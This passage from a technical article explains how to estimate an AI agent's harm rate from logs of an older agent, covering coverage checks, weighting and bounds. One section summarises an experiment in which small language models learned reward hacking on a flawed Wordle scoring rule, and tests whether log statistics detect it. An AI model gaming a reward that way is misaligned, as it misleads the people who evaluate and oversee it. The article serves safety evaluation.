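When the model and the weights are both wrong, their errors multiply. If the model's estimate needs a 5-point correction, weights that are 25% too large overshoot it by only 1.25 points. Weights that are ten times too large overshoot it by 45 points, so the evaluator would have done better to use the model's estimate uncorrected.

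### Several steps

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to whole sessions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They apply the one-step correction at the last step, treat the result as the outcome for the step before, and repeat:

$$D_{T+1}=Y,\qquad D_t=\hat V_t(H_t)+\frac{\pi(A_t\mid H_t)}{b(A_t\mid H_t)}\big(D_{t+1}-\hat Q_t(H_t,A_t)\big).$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$ over all sessions. If every prediction is zero, this is the plain weighted average.

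Suppose a model predicts that direct actions after an error end in harm 5% of the time instead of 12%, but is accurate for sessions without errors. The model alone gives a harm rate of 3.2% for the always-direct agent. For sessions with a direct start and an error, the correction at step 2 raises the average from 5% to 12%. This raises the average for all direct starts to 6.0%, and the correction at step 1 brings the final estimate to 6.0% as well.

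The predictions for a session must come from a model fitted to other sessions. A flexible model fitted to a session's own outcome can reproduce it, leaving little error to correct. Jiang and Li therefore divide the log into parts, predict each part with a model fitted to the rest, and average the results, so that every session is used.

Adding a model improves precision very little when harms are rare. Even with a perfect model, the standard error for the always-direct agent falls only from 0.377 to 0.366 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from which sessions happened to end in harm, and a model that correctly predicts a 2% risk can't identify which one in fifty will end in harm. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can do better without further assumptions about the environment. The gain can be large for common outcomes. If the evaluator counts harmless sessions instead, a perfect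 model reduces the standard error from 1.62 points to the same 0.366.

The experiments used common outcomes and small simulated worlds. In Mountain Car, a standard driving task, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than weighting for all four target policies. In a sailing task, normalised weights did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

### Targeted maximum likelihood

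Epidemiologists use a closely related method called *longitudinal targeted maximum likelihood estimation*. It runs the g-formula's backward regressions, but after each one it shifts the predictions so that their weighted errors add up to zero before moving to the previous step. The average prediction is then doubly robust without any further correction.

With the same faulty model, the adjustment at step 2 raises the predictions for direct second actions from 2% to 3.8% without an error and from 5% to 9.3% with one. Both are still wrong, but after a direct start they have the correct average of 6.0%. The method is designed to estimate the overall harm rate, so the adjusted predictions aren't reliable estimates of risk in particular situations. Unlike the recursive estimator, the method can't give a harm rate below zero or above 100%, provided the regressions predict only valid probabilities.

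Tran, Petersen and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust variance estimation and inference for causal effect estimation* that the usual confidence intervals for this method can be far too narrow when overlap is poor. They cite earlier work that also attributed the problem to rare outcomes. Sessions in which the old policy did something very unlikely would contribute most to the variance, but a log may contain none of them. Tran and colleagues propose a variance estimate that accounts for these missing sessions, and recommend using it as a warning sign. In their simulations, it gave intervals that were, if anything, too wide.

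### What double robustness promises

If the propensities are known and there is overlap, the recursive estimate is right on average however bad the outcome model is, as long as that model was fitted on other sessions. If the evaluator must estimate the propensities, the guarantee is only that the estimate approaches the truth as the log grows, provided either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. Both guarantees depend on the same assumptions about the data as the other g-methods. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, found that combining the two models protected better against misspecification than using one, but they assumed throughout that researchers had measured every confounder.

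If the old agent had never acted directly after an error, every session with an error would have a weight of zero at step 2, so the model's prediction would go uncorrected. The two models that fitted such a log perfectly put the harm rate at 3.2% and 4.4%, and doubly robust estimates using them would give those same wrong figures.

Now suppose the old agent did act directly after errors, but the log doesn't record errors and the evaluator estimates the propensities from the variables it does record. The outcome model, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all give 7.7%, the same as counting matching sessions. Their agreement isn't evidence that 7.7% is correct, because none of the three accounts for errors. Using propensities saved when the agent acted would have given the correct 6.0% here, since they reflect the errors the agent saw.

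## Checking whether the logs cover the new policy's behaviour

All the methods described so far can return a harm rate even when the log contains no relevant sessions, so coverage needs a separate check. Medical researchers often skip this check. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reports that 68% of the studies it reviewed neither mentioned positivity (the coverage assumption) nor described a check for it. Studies that used reinforcement learning failed to mention their causal assumptions more often than studies that used g-methods.

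### Structural and practical gaps

Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguishes two causes of poor coverage. A *structural* gap exists where the old policy could never take an action that the new one would take, for example because a patient's condition rules out a drug. More logs from the old policy can't fill this gap. A *practical* gap exists where the old policy could have taken the action but did so too rarely for the log to contain enough examples.

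We can produce both in the coding example by changing how often the old agent acts directly after an error. The table uses the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted sessions that the weighted log is worth:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of sessions if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single session has all the weight. The log has 20,000 sessions, and the always-direct agent's actual harm rate is 6.0% in every row.

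| Direct actions after an error | Mean weight | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Plain weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 8 | 3,125 | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2,000 | 25 | 1.2% or 11.2% |
| Never | 0.6 | 8 | 1,500 | 1.2% |

In the middle row, about four sessions have a direct start, an error and a second direct action, and each has a weight of 2,000. There is a 60% chance that none of the four ends in harm, in which case the estimate is 1.2%. If one does, it is 11.2%.

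The last row is easier to misread because its weights look healthy. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, warn that sparse data can increase bias without increasing variance. When an action goes from rare in the log to absent, the sessions with huge weights disappear, so the estimate varies less even though it is more biased. Only the mean weight shows the problem here. It is 0.6 instead of 1 because 40% of the always-direct agent's sessions would include an error, and the log contains no match for any of them.

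### Coverage depends on the new policy

Overlap concerns only the actions that the new policy could take. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023) point out in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* that overlap can hold even when a common, stricter version of positivity fails because some action was impossible.

The log in the last row of the table therefore still works for an agent that acts directly except when an error appears, because that agent never takes the missing action. For this agent, the weights average 1, the effective sample size is 3,571, and weighting gives the correct harm rate of 2.8%. An evaluator should repeat the coverage checks for each candidate policy, since a log that works for one candidate may be useless for another, and a general search for rare actions would flag gaps that don't matter.

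### Where AI logs have structural gaps

*Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) attributes gaps in business data to rules and regulations, such as a rule that excludes some customers from email marketing. AI agents operate under many such rules. If the agent that generated the logs always refused to change production databases, the logs can't show what happens when an agent agrees. When a permission check blocked a command, the logs contain the proposed command but not its effect.

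Sampling settings create coverage gaps that are harder to notice. With greedy decoding, the old agent had only one possible response to each history, so any other response from the new agent has no coverage. Top-p sampling removes only the least likely tokens, but a long response gives the new agent many chances to use one of them. If each of the new agent's tokens has a 0.5% chance of being one that the old agent's settings excluded, the old agent could have written only 8% of the new agent's 500-token responses. Grouping responses that issue the same command reduces this problem.

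A new tool creates a gap in the logs' coverage even if the old agent could have typed the tool's name. The environment would have returned an error message with no information about what the tool does.

An evaluator can find many of these gaps before calculating any weights by comparing the two agents' tools, permissions and sampling settings. Practical gaps are harder to rule out this way. Without truncation, a language model assigns every possible token some probability, so strict overlap holds for any text. But if the old agent would have written the relevant command only once in a billion sessions, the logs are unlikely to contain it.

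### Why long sessions lose their value

Small differences between policies add up over a session. Suppose that at each step the old agent chooses between two actions with even odds, while the new agent picks the first action 65.8% of the time. The weight for one step is 0.658/0.5 = 1.316 or 0.342/0.5 = 0.684. These average 1, and their squares average

$$\frac{1.316^2+0.684^2}{2}\approx 1.1.$$

If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a session with $T$ steps is $1.1^T$, and $n$ sessions are worth about $n/1.1^T$.

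| Steps per session | Mean squared weight | Value of 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 91,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 39,000 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 9,200 |
| 50 | 117 | 850 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 7 |

Collecting more data is a poor way to deal with exponential growth. The developer would need about 12 million 100-step sessions to learn as much as from the 50-step sessions in the table.

An effective sample size calculated from an actual log of 100-step sessions would usually be too high, often around 100 instead of 7. The mean squared weight depends mostly on sessions in which the agent picks the first action about 79 times or more. The old agent produces roughly two such sessions per billion, so the log almost certainly has none, and the calculation leaves out the largest weights. The overestimate is largest when the log covers the new policy's behaviour poorly.

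Coverage depends on the number of steps at which the two policies differ. If they differ at only five of the 100 steps, the same log is equivalent to about 62,000 sessions. A developer who has changed only how an agent handles deletions may have good coverage even for long sessions.

### Checking the weights

The evaluator should first check that the mean of the raw weights is close to 1, because a mean far from 1 can reveal that some sessions are missing from the logs altogether. This check doesn't work if the evaluator has already rescaled the weights to average 1.

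The next check is the largest weight, which makes more sense to judge as a share of the total than by its absolute size. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (Spreafico, 2025) treats stabilised weights above about 20 as a sign of poor overlap. This threshold comes from samples of 500 patients, where a weight of 20 is about 4% of the total. In a log of 100,000 sessions, the same weight would be 0.02%.

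Spreafico simulated HIV cohorts in which some patients in poor health always started treatment, making untreated patients in poor health rare. In one scenario, 90% of patients started treatment automatically once their CD4 count fell below 400. The true treatment coefficient was −1.5, with negative values meaning protection. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the weighted estimates averaged −1.82 with a standard error of 0.92, so a single study could have found almost no benefit or twice the true one. Larger samples reduced these errors but did not eliminate them when untreated patients in poor health were very rare.

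Many analysts respond by capping extreme weights, which can hide the warning signs. When Spreafico replaced weights outside the 5th and 95th percentiles with the values at those percentiles, the standard error fell to 0.47, but the average estimate moved to −0.27 and most of the benefit disappeared. The largest weights then looked acceptable, but the mean weight fell below 1. An evaluator should record the largest weights and the mean weight before changing any weights.

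The effective sample size summarises how uneven the weights are but doesn't account for outcomes, so it gives only a rough idea of precision. For the always-direct agent, 3,125 equally weighted sessions would give a standard error of 0.42 percentage points, but the self-normalised estimate has a standard error of 0.37 because the most harmful sessions happen to have the smaller weight. Rare harms need a further check, because if one session in a thousand ends in harm, an effective sample size of 3,000 contains about three harmful sessions, and the estimate may depend on one of them.

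### Finding the gap and estimating the damage

An analyst cannot tell from a poor effective sample size which situations lack coverage. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* describes a way to find them. The analyst first detects areas of poor coverage, then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate those areas from the rest. A deeper tree may separate them more accurately, but its rules are harder to understand.

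The evaluator can apply this to an agent by sampling the new agent's next action at each logged history and looking up that action's probability under the old policy. Histories where the probability is below a chosen limit count as uncovered. The evaluator then uses the tree to describe them by recorded facts, such as the tool, the type of project and whether an error has appeared. In the coding log with the structural gap, the tree would need to split only on whether an error had appeared. This check is limited to histories that the old agent reached, so it can't find gaps further along a path that only the new agent would take.

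The last check is the *parametric bootstrap*, which estimates how much bias the gaps cause. Petersen and colleagues present the method, and Porter gives the steps. The analyst fits models of how people receive treatment and what outcomes follow, then uses them to simulate many datasets of the original size. The true effect in the simulation is known, so the analyst can apply the estimator to each dataset and compare the average estimate with the true effect. Porter suggests treating the bias as a red flag if it is at least as large as the standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion.

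Suppose the coding agent's log has the structural gap, and the evaluator's model predicts a harm rate of 5% for the missing action. The always-direct agent's true harm rate in the simulation is then 3.2%. Plain weighting gives an average estimate of 1.2%, so the bias is 2.0 percentage points, about nine times the standard error. The test correctly detects a problem but understates the real error, which is 4.8 points because the actual harm rate for the missing action is 12%. The g-formula would show almost no bias in the same simulation, since the simulation assumes that the g-formula's model is correct. Porter recommends always including the weighted estimator in the test, because it can't fill gaps with a model's predictions.

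In one of Porter's simulations, some people had only a 0.1% chance of treatment. The true effect was 1, but weighted estimates averaged 1.54. The bootstrap detected 78% of this bias on average, and its bias estimate was larger than the standard error in all ten samples tested. The bias estimate is useful as a warning, but Porter advises against using it to correct the effect estimate. A flexible model may also drop the variable that causes the coverage gap, in which case the simulated data will have better coverage than the real data.

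Tran and colleagues point out that the method takes a lot of computation because it needs many simulated datasets and a new fit for each one. It suits an agent whose sessions the evaluator can summarise with a few variables. For an agent that reads and writes free text, the evaluator would need a realistic simulator of the environment, and the learned simulator in the earlier test was far from accurate enough.

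### When a high effective sample size means little

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested weighting on language models. The study took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The other four were a clone with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor and confusing answers. The study treated GPT-5's quality scores as the truth. The estimators mostly used scores from a cheaper model, calibrated against a sample of GPT-5's scores.

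The raw weights were almost useless, so they were smoothed by making each weight depend on the response's score, then rescaled to average 1.

| Policy | Raw effective sample size | After smoothing | Typical logged responses | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Different prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
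| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Smoothing raised every effective sample size above 80%, but the smoothed estimates ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. Scoring fresh responses from each policy ranked 94% of pairs correctly. The smoothed estimates' poor ranking is a serious failure because one of the policies was deliberately made bad.

Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are. An evaluator could raise it to 100% by giving every response a weight of 1, but then the estimate for every candidate would be the old policy's average score. The smoothed weights probably came close to doing this. Their typical error, excluding the unhelpful policy, was about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, as small as with fresh responses. But the remaining policies were similar in quality, so the old policy's average would be nearly right for each of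 them and wouldn't help rank them.

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error. Choose a set of responses that the new policy often gives. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the new policy's responses in this set and $\beta$ the share of logged responses in it. Then

$$\text{standard error}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any response in the set, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within it. If the old policy rarely gives responses from the set, $\beta$ is small and the limit is high, however cleverly the evaluator adjusts the weights.

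To choose the set, they measure how improbable each response is under the new policy, averaged over its tokens. A response counts as typical if its score is at or below the 90th percentile of scores for the new policy's own responses ($\alpha = 0.9$). The share of logged responses that are typical is the *target-typicality coverage*, shown in the fourth column of the table. They recommend not relying on weighted logs when coverage is below 70%, and only the clone met that threshold.

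This measure explains little of the growth in standard errors in the paper's own results. For the three policies that failed, $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is between 1.3 and 2.1, but the standard errors grew by factors of 24 to 61. Most of the growth must come from mismatch within the typical set. The policy with the different prompt had the best coverage of the three, but its standard error grew by the largest factor.

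Faulty probabilities are another likely cause. The clone used the same model and prompt as the logging policy, so all its weights should have been 1 and its raw effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan had recomputed the probabilities by passing the saved text back through the models, and they suspect that inconsistent token splitting and random variation in the service caused the errors. The 47% is therefore weak evidence about how weighting performs with probabilities saved when the text was generated, although poor coverage would still be a problem.

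The 70% limit also needs care in a safety evaluation. Landesberg and Narayan chose it for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts, but a two-percentage-point rise in a harm rate could be disastrous. The typical set leaves out the most surprising tenth of the new policy's responses, which could include all the harmful ones. Averaging over tokens can hide one very unlikely command in a page of ordinary text.

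Their audit of the cheap grader is more directly useful. They calibrated the grader on the old policy's responses, then compared its scores with GPT-5's for each new policy. The average difference was close to zero for three policies, but the cheap grader overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31. They recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted labels per policy and making no claims about a policy's absolute quality if it fails the audit. That many labels can reveal an error of 0.31 in an average score, but they are far too few for a harm that occurs once in a thousand sessions, since 200 sessions would probably contain no examples.

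### Poor coverage and dangerous behaviour

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small 2026 experiment on whether poor coverage is itself a warning that the new policy is dangerous. A language model with half a billion parameters played Wordle, a word-guessing game, with 156 allowed words. Some versions learned *reward hacking*, which here meant earning more points from a flawed scoring rule while getting worse at solving the puzzles quickly. The flawed rule gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than in the right one.

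The log had 2,000 games. The old policy chose a random word 15% of the time, so it could have chosen any word, and all the gaps in coverage were practical ones. The experimenter knew the exact probabilities and could also run each new policy to find its actual score. The table gives effective sample sizes as fractions of the 2,000 games. The experimenter had decided in advance to distrust any estimate with an effective sample size below 0.05.

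| New policy | Effective sample size | Largest weight | Rare words | Estimated score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar player | 0.64 | 7 | 5% | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 169 | 1% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 42 | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| About as good, higher flawed score | 0.00 | 15 | 12% | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 2,041 | 16% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
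| Hacker that solved more games | 0.00 | 64 | 15% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 223 | 15% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

All three hackers had effective sample sizes that rounded to zero. So did a policy that the experimenter had classified as a hacker before repeat runs showed that its real performance had not declined. The better player also fell below the limit. The worse player rightly passed, because its games resembled the old policy's closely enough for the log to show that its score was lower.

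The policy in the fourth row also shows why an evaluator needs more than one check. Its largest weight was only 15, below Spreafico's warning level, but its effective sample size was under ten games. Both can be true only if the mean weight was below 0.08, which means that almost all the games this policy would play were missing from the log.

The experimenter then compared the hacker that solved more games with a harmless policy whose weights had similar variance. Effective sample size separated the two perfectly across 20 subsets of the log. But effective sample size and five other statistics all failed a test, set in advance, of whether a statistic tracked hacking more closely than distance from the old policy.

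The share of rare words, which the old policy would have played almost only through random exploration, looks more promising. The hackers used these words more than any other policy did. But the policy in the fourth row, whose real performance had not declined, used them as often as the worse player. A hacker could also exploit the scoring rule with familiar words, and a good player might discover useful unfamiliar ones. The experiment used only one random seed to evaluate each policy, and all the hackers learned from scripted examples that exploited the same rule, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

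An effective sample size near zero means the log has too little evidence to judge the new policy, which could be safer or more dangerous than the old one. For example, a coding agent that learned to make backups would fail the same checks as one that learned to delete them, if the old agent did neither.

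## What can be done when coverage is poor

An evaluator whose log fails the coverage checks can still produce an estimate. Petersen and colleagues describe the usual remedies as trade-offs in which the analyst replaces the original question with one the data can answer. The easiest remedies change only the calculation, while the most demanding ones involve collecting new data.

### Capping weights and dropping sessions

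Truncation limits the weight any one session can have in the estimate. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the analyst raises every propensity below some floor, such as 0.05, to that floor. This reduces variance but adds a bias that remains however large the log is.

In the coding log where the old agent acted directly after only 0.1% of errors, a floor of 0.05 cuts the largest weights from 2,000 to 40. This lowers the standard error from 6.9 percentage points to 0.3, but it also lowers the average estimate from the correct 6.0% to 1.3%.

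The bias in a plain weighted estimate of harm always has this direction. Capping makes some harmful sessions count for less and none count for more, so the new agent looks safer than it is. Spreafico makes the general point that truncation plays down people whose treatment was rare but informative. In a safety log, these are the sessions in which the old agent did the dangerous thing it usually avoided. A capped estimate can therefore support rejecting an agent, if it is clearly above the acceptable harm rate, but not approving one. (Self-normalised estimates lack even this property, because capping also shrinks the total weight they divide by.)

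Dropping the uncovered sessions avoids extreme weights but changes the population being evaluated. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that restricting a sample to the area of overlap limits the conclusions to that area. If the old agent never acted directly after an error, an evaluator could drop all sessions with errors and report a harm rate of 2% for the always-direct agent. That rate applies only to the 60% of its sessions without errors, but the agent would also face the other 40% after release.

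Restricting the evaluation by something known when the request arrives is more useful. Suppose the old agent refused every request involving a production database, and these were 10% of requests. The developer can still use the log to estimate the new agent's harm rate on the other 90%. This becomes the relevant rate if the developer releases the new agent only for those requests and continues to refuse the rest.

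### Evaluating a smaller change

Epidemiologists often respond to poor overlap by studying a less drastic treatment strategy. A *modified treatment policy* takes the action someone would have taken anyway and changes it by a fixed rule. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies*, give the example of exercise. A rule could raise anyone who exercises less than 30 minutes a day to 30 and leave the others alone, which is easier to imagine than making everyone exercise for exactly 30 minutes. The analyst can also limit the rule to changes the data cover, for example by increasing a dose only for patients who could plausibly have received the higher one.

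Safeguards for AI agents fit this definition well. For example, a filter that replaces every direct action after an error with a cautious one is a modified treatment policy applied to the old agent. In the original coding log, this filter would reduce the harm rate from 3.3% to 2.1%. To estimate its effect, the evaluator needs examples only of cautious actions after errors, and the old agent acted cautiously after half of the errors.

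Díaz and colleagues point out that such rules need a stronger form of exchangeability. An unrecorded factor that influences several of a doctor's decisions can cause bias even if it has no other effect on the patient, because these rules depend on what the doctor would have decided. This is less of a worry for an agent whose log contains everything it saw, since its random choices at different steps are independent.

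*Incremental interventions* go further and define the new policy entirely by reference to the old one. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of an action by a chosen number $\delta$. If the old agent acts directly with probability $b(h)$ after history $h$, the shifted agent does so with probability

$$q(h)=\frac{\delta\, b(h)}{\delta\, b(h)+1-b(h)}.$$

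Doubling the odds raises a probability of 0.25 to 0.4, and 0.5 to 0.67. If the coding agent's odds of acting directly double at both steps, errors appear in a third of sessions. The harm rate is 1.4% in sessions without an error and 9.33% in those with one, so the overall rate is

$$\tfrac23\times1.4\%+\tfrac13\times9.33\%=4.04\%.$$

The weights stay small because, with $\delta=2$, the ratio for any one step lies between 0.5 and 2, however rare the logged action was. The table also shows larger shifts. Its last column uses the log with the structural gap, where the old agent never acted directly after an error.

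| Odds of acting directly | Harm rate | Effective sample size | Harm rate, log with gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.28% | 20,000 | 2.08% |
| × 2 | 4.04% | 16,100 | 2.27% |
| × 5 | 4.94% | 8,500 | 2.50% |
| × 10 | 5.40% | 5,600 | 2.62% |
| Always direct where possible | 6.00% | 3,100 | 2.80% |

Kennedy's method needs no overlap assumption because it multiplies odds, and odds of zero stay at zero. The figures in the last column are correct for the shifted agent, but that agent never acts directly after an error. A developer who used the rise from 2.08% to 2.80% as a forecast for the always-direct agent would miss more than half of its 6.0% harm rate.

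Long sessions remain difficult. *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (2019) proves that the variance still grows with session length when the new policy only shifts the odds of an action, though exponentially more slowly than when it always takes that action. If the old agent chooses between two actions with even odds and the new policy doubles the odds of one, 100,000 logged sessions of 100 steps are worth about three sessions from the new policy. If the new policy raises the odds by only 20%, from a probability of 50% to 54.5%, they are worth about 44,000.

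Kennedy describes these effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. They can help a developer find out whether harm rises as the old agent becomes slightly bolder. They are less useful for deciding whether to approve a new model, because a new model seldom behaves like the old one with the odds of taking a given action multiplied.

### Grouping text into types of action

Two agents that rarely write the same text may often do the same kind of thing. An evaluator can therefore replace each response with its type, such as "search the web", and compute the weights from the probabilities of the types.

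Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, sorted each turn of a language-model health coach into one of eight types, based on its choice of tool (none, web search, code or email) and style (concise or detailed). Seven students rated 280 turns. The logs didn't include propensities for these choices, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers and capped the weights at 50. The cap affected at most 0.29% of the weights, which suggests that eight types give far better overlap than free text.

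A policy of always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. But this total weighted its components according to each user's health literacy. Always using a tool scored slightly lower on the unweighted objective and on user satisfaction alone. Estimated satisfaction fell by 1.4 standard deviations among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. Seven users divided among four groups are too few to establish such an effect, but the example shows how an average could hide harm to one group. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately and don't claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation under a new policy.

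Their always-tool policy also kept the old coach's way of choosing *which* tool to use. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) explain why such details matter. They prove that the value of a policy over types of action differs from its value in actual use by a gap, which disappears if the new policy chooses among the actions within each type exactly as the old one did, or if all the actions within each type have the same expected outcome.

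Suppose that 99% of the old agent's "delete" commands remove temporary files, with a harm rate of 0.1%, and 1% remove user folders, with a harm rate of 20%. The harm rate across all its deletions is 0.3%. A new agent that deletes equally often, but chooses user folders 10% of the time, has a harm rate of 2.1% for its deletions. An evaluator who records only "delete" will find perfect overlap between the agents, give each logged deletion a weight of 1, and estimate the new agent's harm rate as 0.3%. Separate types for temporary files and user folders would correct the estimate but weaken the overlap. The types must therefore capture whatever affects harm, which is hard to know in advance for a free-text log.

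Schweisthal and colleagues remove the coverage gap by having the old system write the text. Their method picks a type of action, then samples from the old system until it produces an action of that type. This works if the developer is changing only a component that chooses between tools, but not if they are replacing the model.

A softer kind of grouping compares texts by meaning. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) converts responses to embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It then weights the old model's human-labelled responses so that, as a group, they are as close as possible to fresh responses from the new model, and uses the weighted labels to correct an automatic grader's scores. Unlike a doubly robust correction, this correction doesn't vanish when nearly all the importance weights are close to zero. OTROPE had the lowest error in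 the paper's simulations, and kept its advantage as the two models differed more.

This approach is weak for safety because similar text can have very different effects. The commands `rm -rf build/*` and `rm -rf build /*` differ by one space, but the first empties a build folder and the second tries to delete everything on the machine.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses overlap from an earlier moment. In the coding log with the structural gap, the old agent never acts directly once an error has appeared. Before it is clear whether an error will appear, the agent still has some chance of taking a direct second action, and DOLCE computes its weights from this earlier probability. The estimate is correct if the outcome model's prediction error for each action doesn't depend on what happened after that earlier moment. The coding example violates this condition because the model that predicted 5% for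 the missing action is exactly right when no error appears and 7 points too low when one does. DOLCE would therefore give the same 3.2% estimate as that model.

### Weighting situations instead of whole sessions

To avoid multiplying a ratio for every step of a long session, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, ask how often each policy visits each state. The weight for a single step is

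$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)}\times\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_b(s)$ are the shares of time that the new and old policies spend in state $s$.

In the paper's example, the states form a ring. The old policy moves clockwise with probability 0.7, and the new one moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Both spend the same share of time in each state, so the ratio of those shares is always 1. The mean squared weight is 1.76 for a session of any length. Multiplying the action probability ratios over 50 steps instead would make it about 2 trillion.

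One method estimates how often the new policy would visit each state relative to the old policy. In the long run, a policy enters each state as often as it leaves, so the method searches for ratios that satisfy this condition across the logged steps. The old policy must have visited every state, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next.

Agents that read their full history rarely meet these requirements. If the state is the whole history, no state recurs within a session and the ratio of visits is the product of all the earlier ratios, so the method gains nothing. An evaluator could summarise the history by the last tool used, the error status and the number of files changed, for example, but this brings back the problem of grouping. A summary that omits an early change of permissions would put safe and dangerous situations in the same state.

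### Bounds on uncovered behaviour

An evaluator can report the range of harm rates consistent with the log instead of guessing what happens outside its coverage. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into a covered part, which weighting or a model can estimate, and an uncovered part. A harm rate must be between 0 and 100%, which limits the uncovered part without any further assumption. Economists call the resulting limits Manski bounds.

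In the coding log with the structural gap, the covered sessions contribute 1.2 percentage points to the always-direct agent's harm rate. The log contains nothing about the other 40% of its sessions, so

$$1.2\%\;\le\;R(\pi)\;\le\;1.2\%+40\%=41.2\%.$$

The true rate, 6.0%, lies inside this range, whose width equals the share of the new agent's sessions that leave the covered area. The range is wide, but an evaluator cannot narrow it using the log alone, and the single figures from fitted models, 3.2% and 4.4%, hide this. To show that a harm rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need fewer than one session in a thousand to leave the covered area. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of leaving it, about 40% of sessions will.

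Assuming that similar situations have similar risks narrows the range of possible harm rates. Khan and colleagues assume that if two situations are a distance $d$ apart, their risks differ by at most $L\times d$, where the analyst chooses $L$. Suppose the old agent could edit at most 20 files per session, and 2% of its 20-file sessions caused harm. The new agent edits 30 files in 10% of its sessions, and the other 90% contribute 0.9 percentage points to its overall harm rate. With no assumption about the risk at 30 files, the overall rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%. If each extra file changes the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, the risk at 30 files is between 1% and 3%, and the overall rate is between 1.0% and 1.2%.

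Khan and colleagues tested this on clicks from the Yahoo front page, with policies that left 4.3% to 16.8% of the data points uncovered. With $L=1$, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. In a second test, on yeast protein data, the assumption with $L=1$ soon contradicted the covered data as the sample grew, which shows that covered data can be used to reject a value of $L$ that is too small. But no amount of covered data can confirm a value for the uncovered part, because the risk may change more abruptly there.

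They therefore advise against settling on one value of $L$. An evaluator can instead find the largest $L$ at which the upper bound stays below the acceptable harm rate, then ask whether the risk could plausibly change faster than $L$ allows. This question is sensible for the number of files edited but much harder to answer for distances between texts, where most points are far apart and a single space character can matter.

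### Asking experts about actions that nobody took

Experts can sometimes use their judgement to fill gaps in the logs. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, suggest showing clinicians a logged situation and asking what would have happened after a different treatment. The clinician's answer has to account for everything that would follow if the new policy made all later decisions.

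Adding experts' annotations of untaken actions to the log as extra sessions biases the estimate. Tang and Wiens give an example with two equally common situations, one that always ends with a score of 1 and one that always ends with 0, so every policy's true average is 0.5. If an expert correctly annotates an untaken action in the first situation only, the enlarged log contains that situation twice, and the estimate becomes 2/3. To fix this, they divide each session's weight between its logged action and its annotations, so that the session still counts once.

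Correct annotations for every missing action make the estimate unbiased. In the coding log with the gap, if engineers put the risk of a direct action after an error at 12%, the estimate is 6.0%. If they put it at 5%, the estimate falls to 3.2%, the same as the faulty model's. Each percentage point of error in their judgement moves the estimate by 0.4 percentage points.

Tang and Wiens found that the method outperformed ordinary weighting in toy problems and a simulator inspired by healthcare, even when annotations were noisy or missing. Rare harms are harder to annotate, because few people can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. For a coding agent, running the untaken command in a copy of the project would usually be better than asking someone's opinion of it.

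### Designing the next log

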